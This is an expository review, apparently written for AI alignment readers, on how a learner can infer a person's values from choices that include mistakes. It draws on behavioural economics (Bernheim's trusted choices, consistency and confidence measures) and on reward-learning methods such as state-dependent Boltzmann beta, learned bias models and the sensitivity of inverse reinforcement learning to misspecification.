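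Even a model that predicted the worker's every choice would not show which choices were mistakes, because many combinations of values and mistakes could produce the same choices. This problem doesn't arise in tasks with one right answer, but choosing a canteen lunch isn't such a task. A learner therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on knowing the worker's values. Researchers have proposed checking whether people understand their options, whether they choose the same way when the options are easier to understand, whether their choices are consistent, how confident they feel and how long they take. These checks can give a learner good reason to distrust a choice, but none of them can establish that a choice is right.

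### Choices made with correct information

Bernheim proposes trusting the choices that people make when they correctly understand what each option leads to. In his example, Norma has to pick one of two closed boxes, a red one containing apples and a yellow one containing pears. She once looked inside both, but now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas, which she likes better than apples, so she picks it. Bernheim calls this kind of misunderstanding a *characterization failure*. Norma might also prefer pears to apples, so her choice is a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking inside both again.

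This definition is not circular because it refers only to what the boxes contain, what Norma believes they contain, and what she would choose if she knew their contents. An observer can ask her what she thinks is in the yellow box and then let her look. Asking whether she regrets her choice is not enough, because if she opens the box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may have changed her mind. She has identified an error if she says she thought the box held bananas.

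A learner can also use evidence about attention and memory. People tend to pick items near the top of a list, and eye-tracking might show that they rarely look at the rest. If the order stops mattering when there are only two items, the learner can trust choices between pairs and ignore choices from longer lists, without knowing exactly why the order mattered. In the cafeteria where customers take whatever comes first, the learner could find out more by offering them soup and a sandwich side by side.

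Some hard decisions could also be trusted if the person understands the consequences. Bernheim describes a man who would save nothing for retirement if left alone, but 10 percent of his income after seeing advertisements with happy retirees on cruise ships. He doesn't understand what his savings would buy in either case. If an adviser explained the consequences without recommending anything, and the man showed that he understood and then chose to save 8 percent, Bernheim would trust that choice. Few people get such advice, and Bernheim accepts that an analyst may often have to use their simpler decisions to infer what they would choose with it.

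The proposal avoids circular reasoning by making a normative assumption. Bernheim argues that behavioural economists have found errors in people's judgments about how to get what they want, but not in their judgments about what to want. If Norma knows exactly what it is like to eat apples and pears and still picks apples, an analyst who disagrees just has a different opinion about what makes a good life. A learner built on this assumption can't conclude that a fully informed worker wants the wrong things. Many people would accept the assumption, but no observation of the worker's behaviour could establish it.

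Habit is a difficult case. Bernheim imagines an economist who sees that a man never orders salad and theorises that he prefers salad but habit always stops him from ordering it. If no change of setting would overcome the habit, Bernheim does not accept that the man would be better off with salad. By this standard, the worker's soup counts as a preference unless the worker would choose differently somewhere else. A learner could look at what the worker orders in an unfamiliar canteen, but the habit may persist there. Participants in Wagner and colleagues' experiments kept their habits when a familiar option appeared in a new pairing.

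The standard of proof is also high. Bernheim discusses a study in which Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax than when the shop added the tax at the till. The researchers' survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. Shoppers may still not think of it when they pick up the goods, but Bernheim objects that the study asserts this kind of failure without proving it. He suggests that the new tags may have made people think about handing money to the government, which could change how they felt about the purchase without correcting any error.

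### When trusted choices disagree

Bernheim proposes evaluating a person's well-being in two steps. An analyst first identifies the choices that deserve deference, called the *welfare-relevant domain*, and then uses them to rank the options. Bernheim does not require these choices to be consistent with one another. The analyst ranks the options by the rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008). Option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y, anywhere in the domain, when x is available.

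Suppose someone would sell a mug for $3 in one trusted setting but would hold out for $5 in another. Under the Bernheim–Rangel rule, owning the mug is worth between $3 and $5 to this person, and the rule can't narrow the range further. Someone acting on the person's behalf should buy the mug at $2 and refuse it at $6, but gets no guidance at $4. Bernheim proves that this is the only rule that never ranks options in a circle, agrees with the person whenever they always choose one option over another, and never implies that a choice in a trusted setting was a mistake.

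The rule often gives no guidance where advice would be most useful. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, a person plans to do a task and then puts it off on the day, understanding the costs and benefits perfectly well both times. If both choices are in the domain, the rule ranks neither doing the task nor putting it off as better. Many economists would side with the plan and call the delay a bias, but Bernheim rejects this as a general principle. He points out that many cultures value living in the moment, and that people near death tend to regret having worked too hard. He makes an exception for drug addiction, because there is evidence that addictive substances disrupt the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards.

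A learner that followed the rule might therefore be able to tell the worker only that the right amount to save lies somewhere in a wide range. Even a choice as simple as lunch could produce a range, because, as Bernheim notes, people who order a meal a week ahead may choose differently depending on whether they are hungry or have just eaten.

The rule is also very sensitive to slips. If the worker orders soup a thousand times and takes a sandwich once by accident, soup no longer ranks above the sandwich, because the worker has now chosen the sandwich when soup was available. Premise 1 allows for small random errors, so a learner would have to filter them out first or ignore choices below some frequency. Either way, the learner would have to judge which rare choices are errors. Trusting fewer choices makes the ranking more complete, but also makes it depend more on trusting the right ones.

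### Describing the same option in two ways

In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (2022), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi look for errors by offering people the same investment described in a simple way and a complex way. In Bernheim's example, the complex version is $10 invested at 6 percent a day, compounded daily for 15 days, and the simple version is a promise of $24 in 15 days. They are worth the same apart from rounding, because 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 23.97. Someone who forgets that interest also earns interest will add 60 cents a day and expect only $19.

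Suppose the worker thinks a sum due in 15 days is worth three-quarters of the same sum today. The worker will then pay up to $18 for the simple version, but only $14.25 for the complex one if they make the error about interest. At a price of $15, the worker refuses an investment that they would have valued at $18 if they had understood it, and so loses $3. No price can cause a loss of more than $3.75, the gap between the two valuations. If q is the simple valuation, p is the complex one, and the price is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range L dollars wide that includes both, then the average loss is

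(q − p)² / 2L

For prices between $0 and $24, this comes to about 29 cents. A gap twice as wide would cost the worker four times as much on average.

A gap between the valuations does not prove that the worker misunderstood anything, since the wording might have changed how they felt about waiting. So Bernheim also tests whether people understand compound interest. If the worker fails the test, Bernheim excludes the complex valuation from the welfare-relevant domain and keeps the simple one. Oprea's mirrors allow a similar comparison, but they remove the risk as well as changing the description. The two investments here pay the same amount on the same day.

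The simple valuation may also be wrong. *A Method for Evaluating the Quality of Financial Decision Making* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports a proof that the measure can still be interpreted as a loss of well-being when people have other flaws, including unknown ones. The reason is easiest to see when the other flaw affects both valuations in the same way. Suppose the worker is too impatient, and by their own values should count the later payment at seven-eighths of its amount instead of three-quarters. The valuations would then be $21 and about $16.60, with a gap of about $4.40 instead of $3.75. Impatience changes the size of the gap, but it can't reverse the gap's direction or create a gap where the worker understands both descriptions.

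This robustness helps an economist who wants to measure the harm done by misunderstanding interest. It is less helpful to a learner that has to work out what the investment is worth to the worker. The comparison gives the learner a reason to prefer $18 to $14.25, but the right answer in this example is $21.

Ambuehl and colleagues used the method to compare two forms of financial education, one with practice and feedback and one without. The two seemed equally beneficial by the usual measures, financial literacy test scores and whether people's choices move in the expected direction. But only the one with practice and feedback reduced the average bias. In results from 2015, which Bernheim summarises, people had learned about compound interest and said they were using what they had learned. Their valuations of the complex investments also rose, as one would hope, but because of the lesson's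 motivational parts rather than its substance. People therefore raised their valuations whether or not these had been too low. If one person undervalues an investment by $4 and another values it correctly, adding $4 to both valuations corrects the first but makes the second $4 too high.

A learner should therefore be cautious about treating a completed course or a passed test as a reason to trust someone's financial choices. Failing the test is a reason for distrust, but people can pass it and still not apply what they know.

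Changing the description can also help when the error isn't about arithmetic. Bernheim considers a man who will pay less for a bet on heads after a run of heads, because he thinks tails is due. An experimenter could give the two sides of the coin new names before every toss, such as "cats" and "dogs", without telling him which is which. The bet is the same, but the man can no longer connect it to earlier tosses. Bernheim would trust what the man pays for the renamed bets.

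The method works only where someone can construct an option they know is equivalent. Anyone can convert a fixed interest rate into a sum of money, but converting a pension fund that holds shares into an equivalent guaranteed payment requires knowing how much the worker dislikes risk, because the fund's future value is uncertain.

### Consistent choices

Economists have another test that requires no knowledge of what a person wants. If someone has stable values and always acts on them, their choices should be consistent with one another. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) measured this consistency in an experiment with a representative sample of 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts. A computer picked one of the accounts at random, with equal chances, and the person kept only the points in that account.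 The exchange rate between the two accounts changed from decision to decision.

Suppose a person can put up to 100 points in x, up to 50 in y, or choose a mixture, giving up two points in x for each point in y. The person picks 20 in x and 40 in y. In a second decision the limits are reversed, and the person picks 40 in x and 20 in y. In each decision, the person could have chosen their division from the other decision with 80 percent of the budget, and used the rest to get more points. No stable ranking in which more points are better can explain both choices. They violate the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, which excludes such contradictions, including those that involve a chain of several choices.

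An index between 0 and 1 measures the size of the violation. It is the largest number by which one can multiply every budget and have no contradictions left, which is 0.8 in this example. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. Choi and colleagues found that younger people, people with more education and people with higher incomes were more consistent. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes, education and occupations.

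The index's association with wealth suggests that it measures an ability people also use outside the laboratory. But the index describes a person as a whole, and a learner needs to know which of that person's choices to trust. Greater wealth also doesn't prove that someone chooses better, because people differ in how much they want to be wealthy.

Someone can get a perfect consistency score of 1 and still choose badly. For example, a participant might always put everything into account x. When x can hold 50 points and y can hold 100, this person accepts an even chance of 50 points or nothing, although an even chance of 100 points or nothing was available. These choices are perfectly consistent because someone who cared only about the points in x would make them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may use a simple rule to cope with a complex problem, and that their choices may then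 not reveal their true preferences.

They also point out that choices will be consistent with each other if a hidden influence on them stays the same. If the canteen always puts the soup first and the worker always takes the first dish, the worker will seem to prefer soup. A learner can test for this by having the canteen rearrange the dishes, but it can only vary the frames it has thought of.

Inconsistency is better evidence of error than consistency is of good judgment, though the worker's Friday sandwich could look inconsistent too.

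### Confidence and response times

The worker may know that a choice was a guess even if nobody else can tell. Without knowing the worker's values, a learner could ask how sure the worker is or measure how long the worker took to decide.

Lucia (2024) found evidence that confidence and speed help indicate which choices to trust. The standard theory of rational choice under risk includes an *independence axiom*. For example, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should also prefer a coin toss between A and a free holiday to a coin toss between B and the same holiday. Participants complied with the axiom more often when they were confident and decided quickly. Most violations came from people who chose a risky lottery over a guaranteed amount while unsure of their choice. This pattern fits the idea that violations come from uncertainty about what to choose, though they may not be mistakes,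 since people disagree about whether the theory is right.

Response times are hard to interpret unless we also know how confident the person was. A quick answer can mean that the choice was easy or that the person gave up, and a slow one can mean careful thought or confusion. Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026) therefore sort people into four groups by whether they decided quickly or slowly and whether they ended up confident. They use the groups to study how complex a problem seems to different people, rather than how complex it is. Someone who thinks for a long time and is still unsure presumably found the problem hard. Someone who answers quickly without confidence may have found it just as hard and decided not to try.

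People who report their confidence with perfect accuracy may still not choose well. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) proves that three common measures are unrelated in general: how random a person's choices are, how confident the person is of having picked the better option, and how well the person understands the problem, defined as how much the person can expect to gain from choosing. Confidence depends on how often a person is right, while the gain also depends on how much the person loses from each error.

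Suppose two pension funds are equally likely to turn out better. The better fund ends up $100 ahead nine times in ten and $5,000 ahead one time in ten. One adviser can always identify the better fund when the gap is $100 but has to guess when it is $5,000. A worker who follows this adviser is right 95 percent of the time and gains $45 on average compared with tossing a coin. A second adviser has to guess when the gap is $100 but can always identify the better fund when it is $5,000. A worker who follows the second adviser is right only 55 percent of the time but gains $250 on average. The second worker is choosing better, even though the first can be much more confident and makes choices that depend less on chance.

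Chambers and colleagues show that confidence and understanding coincide in tasks that pay a fixed reward for each right answer, because every error loses the same amount. Psychologists often study confidence in tasks of this kind, such as judging which of two quantities is larger, so their results may not carry over to pensions. As a better measure, Chambers and colleagues suggest the amount someone would have to pay the person to switch to the other option. But this matches understanding only if the learner can express the payment in units of the person's own well-being, which would require already knowing a good deal about the person's values.

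### Three methods and three verdicts

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues compared three of these methods in their 2026 experiments, in which people chose between a sure sum and a gamble. The methods gave conflicting answers about which choices were *improvable*, meaning that the person could have done better by their own standards. The first method checked whether participants could fill in a table describing what each option paid. The second treated low confidence as a sign of a poor choice. The third used the reasoning behind Oprea's mirrors and checked whether behaviour in the gambles resembled errors in equivalent tasks without risk.

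Participants tended to choose the sure sum in the gambles and, less strongly, its equivalent in the riskless tasks. Comparing the two patterns therefore suggested that their caution was a mistake. But in several of the experiments, people who felt more confident chose the sure sum more often (a correlation of about 0.2), which suggested that they wanted to be cautious. Participants who had to describe the gambles before choosing got about nine in ten descriptions right, so the check on understanding gave no reason to distrust most of the cautious choices.

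Each method also had its own weaknesses. Participants sometimes accepted a sure sum a dollar below a gamble's average payout and then refused one a dollar above it. Anyone who prefers more money to less has made an error in at least one of those choices, whatever their attitude to risk. This happened in about 6 percent of the 1,614 pairs of choices the researchers examined. In three-quarters of these cases, the participant had described the options correctly both times. People can evidently understand what an option pays and still choose inconsistently, so checking their understanding catches only one type of error.

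Confidence was a reasonable guide in the riskless tasks, where people who felt surer were more likely to pick the larger payment (correlation 0.25 in the main experiment). In the gambles, confidence was almost unrelated to picking the option with the higher average payout. The most confident people responded most to changes in the payments in the riskless tasks, but in the gambles they responded least when the sure sum rose from a dollar below the gamble's average payout to a dollar above it. A learner that calibrated confidence on problems with known answers would therefore misjudge what confidence meant in the gambles.

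*Characterization Failure, Confidence, and Choice*, the registered plan for the experiments, raises the possibility that some participants might mistake the riskless tasks for risky ones. If they did, the comparison of patterns would be unreliable.

Enke and Graeber dispute part of the interpretation of the confidence results. When Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues asked people why they were not fully confident about a gamble, the most common main reason was that they couldn't know for sure what they would get. The researchers concluded that people had misread a question about the quality of their decision as one about the outcome of the gamble. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and asked those who gave this reason what they had meant. In 74 percent of the cases where it was the main reason, people chose the answer that not knowing how much money they would get made them unsure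 which option they preferred. If that is what they meant, most of them had understood the question.

But Enke and Graeber agree that low confidence is not a reliable sign of a mistake, and say they never proposed it as one. In some tasks, confident people are often wrong and unsure people are right. They describe two people who are both unsure about an investment. One knows exactly how much they dislike risk but can't work out which investment suits them. The other doesn't know how much they dislike risk, but makes the best choice possible given that doubt. Only the first person could have chosen better with the information they had. The second person's low confidence shows that they are unsure of their own values, and a learner should be unsure of those values too.

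### Close options and hidden differences

If the worker picks each of two pension funds half the time, the funds may be about equally good by the worker's values. Or one may be much better in a way that the worker has not noticed. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that choices alone do not separate these explanations. In the model, a person compares two options, but it takes attention to find out how they differ. If P is the probability that the person picks fund A over fund B, then

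log(P / (1 − P)) = βΔ + η

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the person would find after full deliberation, β measures how much of their attention the person gives to that difference, and η is a tendency to pick one of the options by default. β can vary from one comparison to the next, unlike in the simplest Boltzmann models, which use a single β.

Suppose there is no default tendency and the worker picks fund A 73 percent of the time. The left-hand side is then 1, so β times Δ is 1. The funds might differ by 1 unit with a β of 1, or by 10 units with a β of 0.1. Watching the worker make the same comparison thousands of times would measure the product more precisely but wouldn't reveal either factor. If β is 0, the choices reflect only the default tendency, however much better one fund may be. If the learner doesn't know η, it can't even be sure which fund the worker would prefer. For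 example, a worker who stays in the default fund nine times in ten could have an η of 2.2 and no preference between the funds.

This makes it hard to build a trusted set by keeping the comparisons that people find easy. A learner that discards every evenly split comparison will lose useful evidence that some options really are about equally good, but if it keeps them all, it will treat some large, hidden differences as zero.

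More structure would help. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024), how easily a person can compare two options depends on the ratio

|v(x) − v(y)| / d(x, y)

where v is the value of an option and d measures how much the options' features differ. Two funds that differ only in their fees are easy to compare. Two that also differ in risk and expected return can be hard to compare even if one is better by the same amount. If a learner could measure d independently, it could allow for it and estimate the difference in value. But it would have to decide which features count and how a difference in fees compares with a difference in risk, and the answers depend partly on what the worker cares about.

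Response times and gaze can help narrow the possibilities because, as Xing notes, they carry information that choices lack. A worker who never looks at the fees has probably not taken them into account, while one who studies both funds for ten minutes and still can't decide may really find them equally good.

A learner could also change the difference in value between two options by a known amount. Suppose the worker picks soup and a sandwich equally often, and the canteen takes a dollar off the soup. If the worker now picks soup 73 percent of the time, the worker is responding to differences of about a dollar, and the two dishes were probably close in value before. If nothing changes, the worker may not be paying attention, and then the learner can infer little from the earlier choices. This inference assumes that the worker pays the same kind of attention before and after the discount.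 A sign announcing cheaper soup could draw new attention to the dishes, and a worker who notices price changes may still never have noticed which dish tastes better.

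## Algorithms that learn values from trusted choices

A learner that has reason to trust the office worker's lunch choices more than their pension choices still has to combine the two. One way is to keep the pension choices as evidence but give them a lower beta.

### A separate beta for each situation

The Boltzmann formula needs only a small change. Let s be the situation in which the person chooses, and let beta depend on it:

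P(a | s) = exp(β(s) R(a)) / Σ_b exp(β(s) R(b))

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposed replacing the constant beta with a function of the situation, β(s). The learner sets β(s) high for lunches and low for pensions, then searches for the reward that makes all the observed choices most probable. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the basic formula by proving that it describes the most random pattern of choices with a given average reward, and so assumes nothing else about the person. Under this formula, a higher beta means that the person's choices fall less far short of the best option on average.

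Suppose a low fee is worth one unit of reward more to the worker than a high fee. In 100 simple choices, the worker takes the low fee 88 times, as the formula predicts at beta 2. In complicated choices, misleading brochures cause the worker to take the high fee 80 percent of the time. The table gives the learner's best estimate of the difference in reward, whose true value is 1.

| Choices the learner uses | Beta 2 for every choice | Beta 2 for simple choices, 0.2 for complicated ones |
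|---|---|---|
| 100 simple and 100 complicated | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 100 simple and 1,000 complicated | −0.52 | 0.15 |
| 100 complicated only | −0.69 | −6.9 |

Each choice pulls the estimate by beta times the gap between what the worker did and what the formula predicted. A low beta therefore limits the damage from the brochures, but only while the biased choices don't greatly outnumber the trusted ones. When the learner has no trusted choices about fees, its estimate has the wrong sign, and lowering beta makes that estimate ten times larger. This happens because the formula implies that someone who chooses almost at random and still takes the high fee 80 percent of the time must like high fees very much. Only a beta of zero, which amounts to discarding the choice, removes the influence of a consistent mistake.

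The learner also needs a way to set the betas. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the learner cannot infer beta from choices unless it has a task whose reward it already knows. Xing's model of attention has the same problem, since choices there reveal only the product of beta and the difference in reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting beta too high can badly damage the inferred reward, and that fitting beta to human data helps even when people have systematic biases.

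Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let a language model set beta for each comparison. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. The researchers took questions that tempt people into well-known errors and paired the right answer with the tempting one. They simulated biased human judges by marking the tempting answer as the preferred one in three comparisons out of four. A second language model estimated the probability D that the preferred answer reflected a bias, and a formula converted it into a beta between 0 and 1:

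β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which beta falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. On the larger of two datasets, the model answered correctly 42.4 percent of the time before this training and 67.6 percent afterwards. Training on the same comparisons with a fixed beta reduced its accuracy to about 1.7 percent. The value chosen hardly mattered, because a single beta rescales all the rewards without changing which answer gets the higher reward.

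This success depended on the questions having right answers. Horter and colleagues used examples with known answers to choose k and θ. For the 21 biases the judging model detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, the method raised the share of right answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed beta. For the four it detected little better than chance, the gain was at most one point. The judging model also considered which answer the person had picked, not only whether the question was misleading. That works for arithmetic and logic, but no judge can tell from the worker's choice of soup that the worker should have preferred a sandwich.

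### Learning mistakes from tasks with known goals

Another approach is to learn what kind of mistakes a person makes. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and any move could slip sideways. One simulated person planned perfectly and five had biases:

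- The naive planner heads for a large reward but gives in to a smaller one on the way.
- The sophisticated planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer, riskier route to avoid it.
- The myopic planner looks only a few steps ahead.
- The overconfident planner underestimates the chance of slipping.
- The underconfident planner overestimates it.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula, which made twelve in all.

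The first algorithm starts with 7,000 grids for which both the rewards and the person's behaviour are known. It trains a neural network to predict the behaviour from the rewards, so that the network becomes a model of the person's planner. Then it holds the network fixed and, for each of 1,000 grids with unknown rewards, adjusts its estimate of the rewards until the network's predictions match what the person did.

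The second algorithm has no access to the person's rewards. It simulates 7,000 examples of perfect planning and trains the network to imitate them. It then uses this network to make an initial estimate of the rewards behind 8,000 examples of the biased person's behaviour, and adjusts the network and the rewards together to improve the fit. Starting from perfect planning builds in the normative assumption, because the search should end near where it began.

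Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly for the reward it inferred and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward that plan earned. All the methods in this table used the same type of network.

| Method | Average score across the twelve simulated people |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| First algorithm (some known rewards) | 89.5% |
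| Second algorithm (near-optimal start) | 86.4% |
| Second algorithm without the near-optimal start | 2.6% |

The last row confirms how much the normative assumption matters. Without it, nothing in the algorithm favored a sensible decomposition over one in which the person plans against their own wishes.

Learning the planner worked better than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that using a neural network, which only approximates planning, hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact calculation scored 98.1 percent, while both learning algorithms scored below 89 percent. The exact calculation also beat both algorithms on all five biased planners without noise, even though it did not account for their biases.

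Their conclusion holds less well for noisy behaviour. On the noisy version of the perfect planner, the exact calculation scored only 8.7 percent and the first algorithm 91.4 percent. But assuming Boltzmann rationality scored 90.7 percent, so allowing for noise accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The scoring was also lenient. A planner without noise usually ends up on the best square, and a learner that identifies this square can score well without knowing what any other square is worth.

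A trusted set could supply the known rewards that the first algorithm needs. If simple choices show that the worker dislikes fees, the learner can measure how often a long brochure leads the worker to pick the more expensive of two otherwise identical funds. It could then correct for that effect in choices that depend on the worker's attitude to risk, which the simple choices reveal little about. This works only if the brochure distorts choices about risk in the same way as choices about fees.

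Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used a two-step method to handle one type of mistake, false beliefs about what one's actions will do. A driver who skids on an icy road, for example, may have misjudged the ice rather than wanted to skid. The algorithm first uses a person's actions in tasks with known goals to find the beliefs that would make those actions sensible. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. A single known task isn't enough, because any behaviour in it would make sense if the person believed that every action led straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals rule out that explanation.

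In a simulated grid world, the method recovered accurate rewards from people with false beliefs, while ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did not. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than guessing but much worse than the two-step method. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, and their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game. The researchers built an assistant that worked out where each action would have taken the craft in the slower game and steered it there in the real one. Players then crashed less and landed successfully more often.

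The fitted beliefs were useful, but the players may not have held them. Someone who understood the game perfectly but had slow reactions might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues also tested reward inference only on simulated people, so the experiment with real players shows that the method can help someone act but doesn't show that it can discover what they value.

### Watching someone who is still learning

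A new employee hasn't tried most of the canteen's dishes, so what they order in the first weeks reflects exploration as well as taste. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices, using two models of how the person improves.

In the first model the person is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that the average shortfall of their choices from the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can find the best option by guessing each day that it is whatever the person chose the day before. Anyone who acted on these guesses would lose at most slightly more in total than the person loses while learning.

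No method can recover the rest of the reward from a no-regret learner. In the proof, someone takes soup every day from the start. They have no regret whether all the dishes are equally good or soup is the only one worth eating. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, so any estimate must be far from the truth in at least one of them, and observing them for longer does not help.

In the second model the person follows the Boltzmann formula, using their current estimate of each dish's reward, and these estimates approach the truth over time. The observer can now measure the difference between any two dishes from how often the person takes each one:

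R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) log(share of a / share of b)

If the employee takes soup 60 percent of the time, a sandwich 30 percent and salad 10 percent, then at beta 1 soup is worth about 0.7 units more than the sandwich and 1.8 more than the salad. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if the observer knows beta and the employee learns fast enough and keeps taking every dish now and then. The guarantee weakens as the employee takes any dish less often. They leave open whether similar guarantees hold for errors in predicted behaviour rather than in the rewards.

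The Boltzmann learner reveals more because they never stop choosing inferior dishes, and how often they choose them shows how inferior those dishes are. An algorithm that trusts only perfectly practised choices loses this information. It learns that the person ranks soup first, but not by how much. That is not enough for advice about a pension, which depends on how much the worker cares about one thing compared with another.

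### The cost of using only easy choices

Even a person who does make occasional mistakes reveals little when one option is far better than the other. Take two options whose rewards differ by Δ. The probability of choosing the better one is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

Let y be 1 if the person takes the better option and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the probability of what they did is

y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)

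The slope of this expression with respect to Δ is β(y − P), the pull that one choice exerts on the estimate. Statisticians call the average of the squared slope the *Fisher information*. It measures how precisely a set of observations can pin down an unknown number. Since y is 1 with probability P, its average squared distance from P is P(1 − P), so the information in one choice is

I = β² P(1 − P)

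At beta 1, a choice between two equally good options has P = 0.5 and carries 0.25 units of information. If the options differ by 5, P is about 0.9933 and the information is about 0.0066. A learner therefore needs about 38 of these easy choices to get as much information as one choice between equally good options.

With 100 choices between equally good options, the learner can estimate the difference between them with a standard error of 0.2. If the options differ by 5, the same formula gives a standard error of about 1.2. Even that understates the uncertainty, because there is a 51 percent chance that the person never takes the worse option, in which case the best-fitting difference is infinite.

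A learner gets the best evidence from people who choose reliably between options of nearly equal value, so it should not seek out erratic people. When two options differ by one unit, a choice carries 0.01 units of information at beta 0.2 and 0.20 at beta 1. The information peaks at 0.44 when beta is about 2.4 and the person picks the better option 92 percent of the time. It falls at higher betas only because the person almost never errs, and the learner can make up for that by finding options that are closer in value.

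A choice can be easy because one option is much better, or because comparing the options takes little effort. Someone who has eaten both soup and sandwiches hundreds of times can decide with little effort whether the soup is worth a dollar more, even though it may be a close call. A trusted set should contain many choices like this. But an algorithm that selects choices because the person was quick, confident and consistent will tend to collect those where one option is much better.

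*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses Fisher information and each person's beta to decide which comparisons to request and whom to ask. In simulations, the method still worked when its estimates of beta were moderately wrong. A learner that only observes people cannot choose its questions, but it can give more attention to the close choices it sees.

### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

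Laidlaw and Russell (2021) argue in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that people reveal more of their values when they don't know which decision is correct. They use cases like that of a traveller whose perfectly accurate test shows no disease. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, so the decision is easy to get right, but it does not show how anyone weighs public health against personal freedom.

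The main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the harm of treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c the harm of failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected harm is (1 − q)c from treating and q(1 − c) from not treating, so treating is better whenever q is greater than c. A doctor who starts treating patients when the probability reaches 20 percent has a c of 0.2, and so regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

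If the doctor sees only patients whose condition is certain, q is always 0 or 1 and every value of c leads to the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of such decisions can identify c. When patients' conditions are uncertain, the learner can estimate c from the probability at which the doctor begins to treat. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.

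The doctor does not have to be perfectly rational. Suppose they look only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignore the other tests. If the learner has this information, it can calculate the probability of a heart attack given those two measurements and find c as before. Without this information, it can still find c under some further conditions, but it needs many more decisions.

However, Laidlaw and Russell show that if the learner knows only that the doctor's average loss is slightly above the minimum, even unlimited data may not determine c exactly. Premise 1 of the trusted-set approach, that people are near-rational, therefore needs to include an assumption about the form of their errors as well as their size. The Boltzmann formula does this by assuming that errors are random.

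Their argument also assumes that the learner knows the true probabilities and that the doctor tries to minimise average loss. Suppose a doctor with a c of 0.2 believes patients have a 20 percent chance of a heart attack when the true figure is 10 percent. The doctor treats them, and the learner infers a c of 0.1. This implies that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, rather than four times. Uncertain decisions carry more information about values, but they also give people more opportunity to misjudge the odds. A trusted set could still include such decisions when they come from people who have made many similar ones and had prompt feedback, such as experienced emergency doctors.

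### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

All these methods rely on a model of the person that is bound to be at least slightly wrong. Hong and Bhatia prove that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward when actions are continuous, such as how hard to fire a thruster. They prove this by altering the person's tendencies only at the exact actions in the learner's data. Natural biases are unlikely to match the data so precisely.

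Their more hopeful theorem requires a condition called *log-concavity*. Roughly, if a rise in the reward for soup makes the worker less likely to take a sandwich, a further rise must not make the sandwich more likely again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

Here c is a positive number that measures how strongly the condition holds (it is unrelated to the doctor's c). The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Hong and Bhatia tested the relationship with simulated people who were short-sighted or misjudged the effects of their actions, and with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander. The error in the reward shrank as the model improved, but they also describe a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

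Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic, concluding that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also object to measuring those errors by squared distance. Suppose a sandwich has a reward of zero. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for soup are almost equal but lead to opposite choices, while rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but lead to the same choice. Skalse and Abate instead put rewards on a common scale, where the distance between two rewards is zero only if they rank all courses of action the same way. They add that the earlier proofs assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data seldom provide, and leave unclear how often log-concavity holds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continues this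 work by examining how much error one would have to remove from a model to make its inferences accurate.

The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and Bhatia ran experiments with a few natural biases and a single unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad. Learning how much the worker likes soup is closer to this situation. Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee across a whole set of possible rewards, which is closer to learning everything the worker values.

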